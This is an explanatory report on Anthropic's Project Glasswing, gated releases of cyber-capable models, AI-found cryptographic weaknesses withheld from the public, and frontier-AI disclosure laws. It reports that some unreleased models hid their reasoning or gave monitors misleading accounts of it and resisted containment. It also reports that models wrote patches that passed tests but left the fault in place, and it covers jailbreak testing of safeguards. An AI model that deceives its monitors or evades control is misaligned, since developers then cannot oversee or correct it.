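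The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September, and calls this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts use different definitions. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to its report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, which outsiders cannot count.

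Many of the unfixed flaws may not matter much. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos Preview in the spring. After hours of checking, only one remained, and it was minor. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that secrecy and timely repairs protected users.

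AI can help write repairs too, but in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report that few repairs succeeded when they had two frontier models fix six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed only some of the routes, or wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Because the study covered only six difficult flaws, it is weak evidence of how models handle routine ones.

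On 16 November Anthropic shortened the time it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The company said that models can now help to write fixes, and that independent rediscovery has become more common, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for three months. VulnCheck's figures fit the second reason, since the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. A jump this sudden may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic records duplicates.

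A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Anthropic had held back some serious flaws past the old 90-day limit and given the maintainers another 30 days. On the public evidence, open-source maintainers have not fixed flaws as fast as they are found. Even so, Project Glasswing has fixed hundreds of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

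Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and cost less than half as much.

Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch harmless requests, including most of those about biology. Anthropic said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

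The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it is concerned that someone could release the resulting model without safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so this is another case where a company has both safety and competitive reasons for the same secrecy.

Outsiders tried to defeat the safeguards before the release. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, people competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI, the British government's testing institute, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect. To help detect them, it keeps records of all use of these models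 for 30 days.

Anthropic had made general release depend on safeguards and had set no target for fixing the reported flaws. When Fable 5 came out, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still unfixed, and the classifiers were the only safeguard against users finding them with the model.

Three days after the launch, the US government's export-control order took both models off the market. The government withheld Fable 5, which its developer considered safe to sell, for almost three weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

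Anthropic has kept the same division since. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 went on general sale in September and November, while Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Other models have overtaken some of the restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off. The public's protection now depends more on filters than on withholding the most capable models.

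### Favouritism, proof and publicity

Most of the launch partners were among the largest companies in the world, and three of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Their smaller competitors had to work without the model. In Anthropic's defence, the large partners make software that billions of people use, so when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, it protects far more people than its own staff. The Linux Foundation was also a partner, and open-source maintainers could apply for access.

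Access has also widened. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes three levels of access that Anthropic opened in October, to which any security team can apply. This answers much of the complaint about large companies, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

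A harder objection is that outsiders could not check the danger Anthropic described. Readers of the system card had to trust the company even on small points. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation that was attributed to Mythos Preview but had come from Opus 4.6. Someone without access could hardly have spotted the error.

Some independent evidence exists. Maintainers have now fixed hundreds of the flaws, and maintainers who fix a flaw generally accept that it is real. AISI also tested the model on simulated company networks. In a December 2026 report on newer OpenAI models, AISI noted that Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended network. This supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in skill, but it does not show that the model could have broken into a well-defended company, or that all the thousands of flaws were serious.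 Such evidence depends on whether outside evaluators are free to publish what they find.

Garrity wondered whether Project Glasswing was "an overhyped marketing campaign", as critics had wondered about GPT-2. Mowshowitz defends the decision to withhold the model in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card. He argues that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what harm it might do, whereas Anthropic could point to working attacks on widely used software.

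Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales and paid for much of the partners' use, but the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The partners included some of the most valuable customers in the industry, and the warning, though well founded, was also good advertising. A narrow release in April may also have suited Anthropic because it needed less computing capacity. In June, the company limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it was unsure it would have enough.

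### How long the lead lasted

A commentary in Lawfare argues that restriction will fail because everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their own systems and those of companies. Anthropic also said in April that the capability would spread. The remaining disagreement is whether a few months' delay is worthwhile, which depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws people fix in that time.

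| Model | Date in 2026 | Weeks after 7 April | Who could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | by 23 June | 11 | registered organisations | beat Mythos 5 on key tests |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), limited access | 14 August | 18 | selected security partners | 84.5% on CyberGym; Mythos Preview had 83.1% |
| GLM-5.3, weights | about 28 August | 20 | anyone | same model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), weights | 4 November | 30 | anyone | AISI found it about equal to Mythos 5 |

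The OpenAI result, reported in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), means that Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted at most about 11 weeks. But OpenAI restricted its model too, so its result did not make the capability available to everyone.

The date when anyone could download a similar model matters more to defenders. GLM-5.3 reached that point after about 20 weeks by its CyberGym score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro after about 30 weeks by AISI's broader test. CyberGym measures only one part of hacking, so the 20-week figure may be too short. This range, roughly five to seven months, is close to the gap AISI had estimated in July. It also resembles an earlier result from CAISI, a US government testing centre, whose *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6,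 released in February.

Z.ai imitated part of Anthropic's approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is less than half the shortest deadline Anthropic's new policy gives maintainers for an ordinary flaw.

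By the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out, maintainers had fixed between 97 and 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Five months gave well-staffed companies enough time to fix much of what they found, but many volunteer projects needed longer. The skill that justified the restriction in April was soon no longer exceptional. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

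### The November warnings and the pause

In April Anthropic mainly feared that people would misuse Mythos Preview. By November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also worried about what newer models might do on their own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

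Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The sources were anonymous and Mills does not describe the tests in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour was. But neither company's reply disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricted access keeps a hacking tool from criminals, but it offers much less protection against a model that deceives its own developer. Restricting access may even increase that danger if employees give the model important work while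 fewer outsiders can examine it.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had applied the same condition to Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5.2, then three weeks old, stayed on sale.

The pause on release does not stop Anthropic from using new models itself, so Amodei added two measures that delay its own work. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced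 AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. The group estimates that the delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

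## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026: warning without details

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that software makers could repair the flaws it found. Later in 2026, AI models found weaknesses that no software maker can repair, because they are in the mathematics of encryption. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had reported such discoveries, without naming the companies or the affected systems. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves and confirmed they would keep their methods secret.

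### Two sets of findings

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a different result about encryption, and many people confused the two.

The published result concerns systems meant to replace today's encryption. A large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could break most public-key systems now in use. Nobody has built one large enough to do this, but governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such attacks. The US standards body NIST has approved two important post-quantum systems that rely on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

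A lattice is a regular grid of points. On squared paper, anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, the same task can be extremely hard. Designers often choose grids with extra structure because they allow shorter keys, and accept the risk that the structure may help an attacker.

Anthropic's papers describe a faster quantum method for some structured lattices, which its researchers found using AI. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that its running time grows "quasi-polynomially", far more slowly than cryptographers had assumed. In an idealised example, a problem of size 1,024 might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. But 2¹⁰⁰ is still an enormous number, and the real method has so much overhead that it would apparently be impractical even on a large quantum computer.

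*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), adds that the papers do not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers or weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also judged that the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Anthropic was a little more cautious and said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

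The withheld findings concern cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not disclose whether the weaknesses were the same.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
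| Concern | some post-quantum systems | some systems now in use |
| Made public | papers, 30 November | only that weaknesses exist |
| Quantum computer needed | yes | not disclosed |

The confusion could do harm, because people who thought the government was warning about the new systems might not adopt them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice research on the day it came out. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

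### From rumour to official warning

According to VandeHei's Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), AI companies had been discussing the problem privately with the US government since the summer. The matter stayed secret for months, but by late November rumours had reached Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin. When his blog readers asked about them, he confirmed he had heard of a real result, and said he could neither dismiss nor vouch for the more alarming stories. Critics accused him of spreading rumours, and one demanded that the university fire him. On 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation of a code-breaking discovery at OpenAI or Anthropic.

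The lattice result leaked first. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been briefed on it, posted a hash of the paper's title, as Anthropic does with the details of unrepaired software flaws. But a hash hides a text only if nobody can guess it, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to suggest plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published its papers on 30 November. Aaronson wrote that day that he didn't understand why the company had not released them as soon as the rumours began, since the papers posed no imminent threat. He still could not trace the rumours of something worse.

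On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems, which hold classified and other sensitive government information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office also issued a joint statement for a wider audience.

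Eight technology companies supported the government's advice that night: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they urged organisations to migrate "as soon as possible" but didn't mention any discovery. Meta soon joined them, according to a later version quoted in Birchler's *Hello, post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

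The British response on 3 December gave the public more information. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which had kept its own discovery of public-key cryptography secret for decades. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research. Whitehouse had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He would not name the affected systems, and he referred questions about who made the discovery and about its secrecy to the NSA.

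On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

The next day VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause work in this area. He wrote that a third company, Google, had made similar but smaller advances. He also wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed accounts that it had requested a pause. VandeHei attributed the request to the administration as a whole, so the NSA's denial does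 not rule out a request from another office.

### How urgent is the threat?

Officials described the danger differently. The NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and the two other agencies wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse went further and said there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

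These statements can all be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, particularly for a government that needs to keep secrets for decades. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat also leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets, or a widespread one some years away. The British wording excludes any immediate threat, even to a few targets.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, added little information. On 3 December it expressed confidence in its post-quantum systems, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised an earlier date for retiring the old systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no affected system and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

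The deadlines vary more than the wording.

| Organisation | Target for moving to post-quantum systems |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | first half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 |
| Britain, highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |

The US and Google set their dates before December, and the NCSC did not change its timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, had planned to finish several years from now and brought the date forward sharply. This suggests that they take the danger seriously, but they are also young companies with modern systems that can move faster than a government, and a slow response would embarrass them.

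The warnings left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change systems quickly.

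Some cryptocurrency holders may have acted on the warning. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address. The transfers came hours after the US warning, which suggests a precaution, but the owners did not explain them, and four wallets are a tiny part of the market.

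### What a warning without details does

A warning can protect information even if no attacker can yet break the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years, and an eavesdropper stores them and learns to break the old encryption in ten years. He will eventually read four years of records if the hospital takes four years to replace its encryption, but only one year of them if it finishes in one year because of a warning. The warning can't protect records he has already stored, and publishing the method as well could let him start reading them much sooner.

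Rivals can also learn from the warning that the search is worthwhile. A mathematician or a foreign intelligence agency now knows that AI models have found weaknesses in systems that had survived years of study, and can direct other models at the problem. In 1942 Georgy Flerov had to infer the existence of an American bomb programme from missing physics papers, whereas in 2026 the government announced the discovery. The lost secrecy may not matter much, because two companies had already found weaknesses separately and others were likely to look.

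Practical advice can reveal more than officials intend. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods that the agency does not approve for government use. At least one outside expert then used the list to guess what the AI companies had found. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos similarly worried that commenting on the Pennsylvania scientists' book could reveal too much. But defenders need specific advice. If officials treat all the old systems alike to avoid giving hints, a company with limited money cannot tell which to replace first.

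Rumours spread because the best-informed people cannot correct them. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed, called the matter urgent and said he could not yet give all the details. The main official source was the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust and whose eavesdropping staff could exploit a secret weakness.

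Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could put important systems out of service. He compares it to the effort to prevent computer failures in 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. But a mild warning might have achieved little. Whitehouse complained that some organisations treated the British deadlines as optional. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a researcher who was surprised by the NSA's warning because such warnings are rare, and this rarity probably helped it get attention.

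If the companies told the government in the summer, the public waited several months for a warning. Because the exact discovery dates have been withheld, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was spent checking the results and how much deciding what to say. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

### Why a mathematical weakness has no patch

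Coordinated disclosure works well for an ordinary software flaw, because maintainers can write a patch and send it to users. The finder often sets the publication date in advance, whether or not the patch will be ready. The deadline keeps maintainers from ignoring the report, and publication lets other programmers avoid the same mistake.

A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it, even if the programmers made no mistake. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot change the devices that use it. Two computers can use a new system to communicate only if both support it, so companies often have to keep the old one running for customers who have not upgraded.

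Some of the replacement is easy. Martin quotes Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Replacement is harder for some machines that use digital signatures to check that their built-in software is genuine. The signature system may be fixed in a chip at the factory, and the NSA warns that replacing it can mean replacing the hardware. An attacker who could forge those signatures might install malicious software that the machine would accept as genuine.

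A deadline like Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious software flaws would therefore expose systems that nobody could replace in time. But without a deadline, weaknesses can stay secret and unfixed, which deadlines were meant to prevent. Other designers went on building vulnerable ciphers while IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce both risks by naming the affected systems first and publishing the method only after most of the important users had replaced them. They have announced no such plan.

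The rules governing the decision are also unclear. The companies describe withholding the details as their own policy, made in consultation with the government, but Britain received the information through classified channels. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws that it finds itself. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

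Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the agency had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, and had exploited it. The NSA denied this. Soghoian argues that if the agency also knew of the new weaknesses, disclosing them earlier would have allowed a cheaper and calmer migration. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions about disclosure.

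### Proving a result without revealing it

The public has to trust the companies and governments when they say the withheld findings are real. Cryptographers can reduce the need for such trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose that Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ.

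1. Ben holds one ball in each hand and shows them to Ana.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
3. He shows them again, and Ana tells him whether he swapped them.

If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

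In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim that it had a quantum algorithm that could break one form of widely used encryption. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* (*Scientific American*) that the algorithm would need 1,175 logical qubits, the error-protected units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates were at least 20 times higher. The record in July was just under 100 logical qubits, so the attack was still impossible in practice. Google hid the algorithm because it feared that others would misuse it or quickly improve it.

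Bischoff gives two reasons why the attempt backfired. First, the proof was faulty. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that it could "prove" false claims, including that the algorithm worked without any of the logical operations it needed. Google corrected the flaw in mid-April. Second, the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Some experts also objected in principle that other scientists cannot build on a hidden method, and worried that companies would make such proofs routine.

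The first failure was in how Google built the proof, and outsiders found it because Google had published the proof for them to test. The second shows a limit of zero-knowledge proofs themselves. A sound proof doesn't reveal the method, but it cannot stop the method from leaking through another source or prevent others from working it out.

A similar proof would only partly suit the December findings. It could settle whether the weaknesses were real, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to state exactly what they could do, and to which system. They have so far withheld this information. Disclosing it would help defenders decide what to replace first, but would also give rivals a precise target.

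### Should the research pause?

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption, and notes that AI companies are responsible for their own security. A pause in the work would leave fewer results to steal. Defenders might also lose little in the short term, since they already know they should move to post-quantum systems and a better attack on the old ones would not change that advice.

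Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, opposes slowing the research. She supports private reporting and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but treats that as separate from whether to look for such discoveries. Cryptographers trust a system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries, so a pause among legitimate researchers would leave adversaries free to make them first. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

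Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their defence. They write that they test unreleased models on cryptography to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also obstruct honest academics, since Anthropic's filters already block many harmless requests. If so, the companies could continue research that outsiders would find harder to do with the same models.

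The choice depends partly on how soon others could find the weaknesses without stealing them. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, while Britain's deadline for migrating its most important systems is the end of 2030. If a similar gap applied to cryptography, a pause would stop being useful long before the migration was complete. The gap may be longer here, because the findings came from unreleased models and a working attack would apparently need a lot of computing power. In that case, protecting the results from theft could allow valuable extra time for the migration.

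A pause could also be narrower than the one VandeHei describes. The companies could stop developing attacks on the systems now in use but continue to test the replacements. The lattice papers examined systems that the world is about to adopt, when changing them is still relatively easy. Stopping that work would leave their weaknesses for someone else to find after the migration.

Any pause would need wide support, as Szilard found in 1939 when he asked for silence about fission and the French refused. The reported request went only to American companies, and VandeHei could not find out whether all of them had complied.

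## Disclosure laws, outside evaluators and trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on how much to reveal about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have set minimum rules for disclosing more routine information about frontier models. Developers must explain how they manage serious risks and must report serious incidents to officials, but they can usually leave trade secrets out of what they publish. Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but their contracts limit what they can publish. The US government has kept secret its own procedure for testing models.

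### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, secures model weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

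Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law excludes help that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

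California's duty to report also covers some models that never go on general sale. Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use the model for anything other than developing or evaluating it. Anthropic let its Glasswing partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, so the law probably required Anthropic to publish a transparency report. The system card Anthropic published went far beyond the legal minimum.

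Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choice. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. Only a handful of companies are large enough to qualify, so the office may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

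The definition of an incident leaves a large gap, because a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft has led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. By then the thief could have made many copies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with the same revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

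Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

The EU's AI Act (2024) relies more on confidential disclosure to a regulator. A developer of a general-purpose model must document its architecture, number of weights, training methods and computing power, and give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. OpenAI left most of these facts out of its GPT-4 report. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which removes the exemption. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The main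 document that the Act requires developers to publish is a summary of the training data.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk, and to publish a summary if doing so helps manage the risk.

### One dangerous result under each law

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that its new model, with the safeguards off, helps novices complete 14 of the 20 steps needed to make a dangerous virus. Novices with only a search engine complete five. The developer wants to hide which steps the model helped with, because a criminal could use the list. It also wants to hide the training technique that made the model so capable, because a rival could copy it.

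In California the company must summarise the result when it releases the model. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't have to send that text to any official, and nobody has to approve the redactions. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but would need a reason to suspect one. That reason would most likely come from an employee, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations.

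The company may not need to redact anything, because the law requires only a summary. The company could arguably write that the model gives novices some help and that safeguards reduce the risk, without giving any figures. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not vague ones. If the company uses the model only internally, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

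In the EU, the company would have to document the test for the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The office can ask for more information and evaluate the model itself. It can therefore compare the public summary with the full result, which Californian officials cannot routinely do.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Published on release | summary of the risk assessment and its results | a summary, from companies that signed the code, where it helps manage the risk |
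| Officials only | summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | technical documents and test results; incident reports |
| What the company may leave out of the public version | trade secrets; details that threaten security or safety | commercially sensitive details; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who can check what it left out | nobody routinely | the AI Office |

In New York, officials would receive the result within 72 hours only if it were part of a critical safety incident, and a worrying test score alone is not normally one. In Illinois, from 2028, an independent auditor could compare the company's public account with its internal records. How much the public benefits will depend on what the auditor is allowed to publish.

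### Training data

The people who most want to know about training data are usually authors, artists and privacy regulators. Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks for the main public datasets and, for text and images collected from the web, the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. It asks for much less about data that the developer licensed privately, partly to protect trade secrets.

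The duty began in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five summaries. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss developers of the model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although some leading companies had included a paragraph or two about data in other documents.

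Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. The small teams' success shows that the work is feasible, but a large company might risk more by disclosing. An open-source project has few commercial secrets to lose, and authors are less likely to sue it for large sums.

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013. According to the legislative summary in the State of California's *SB 53*, developers had to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026 for any generative AI system released since the start of 2022. The law applies to systems available to Californians, with no minimum size or revenue. The documentation must cover 12 points, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Unlike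 SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

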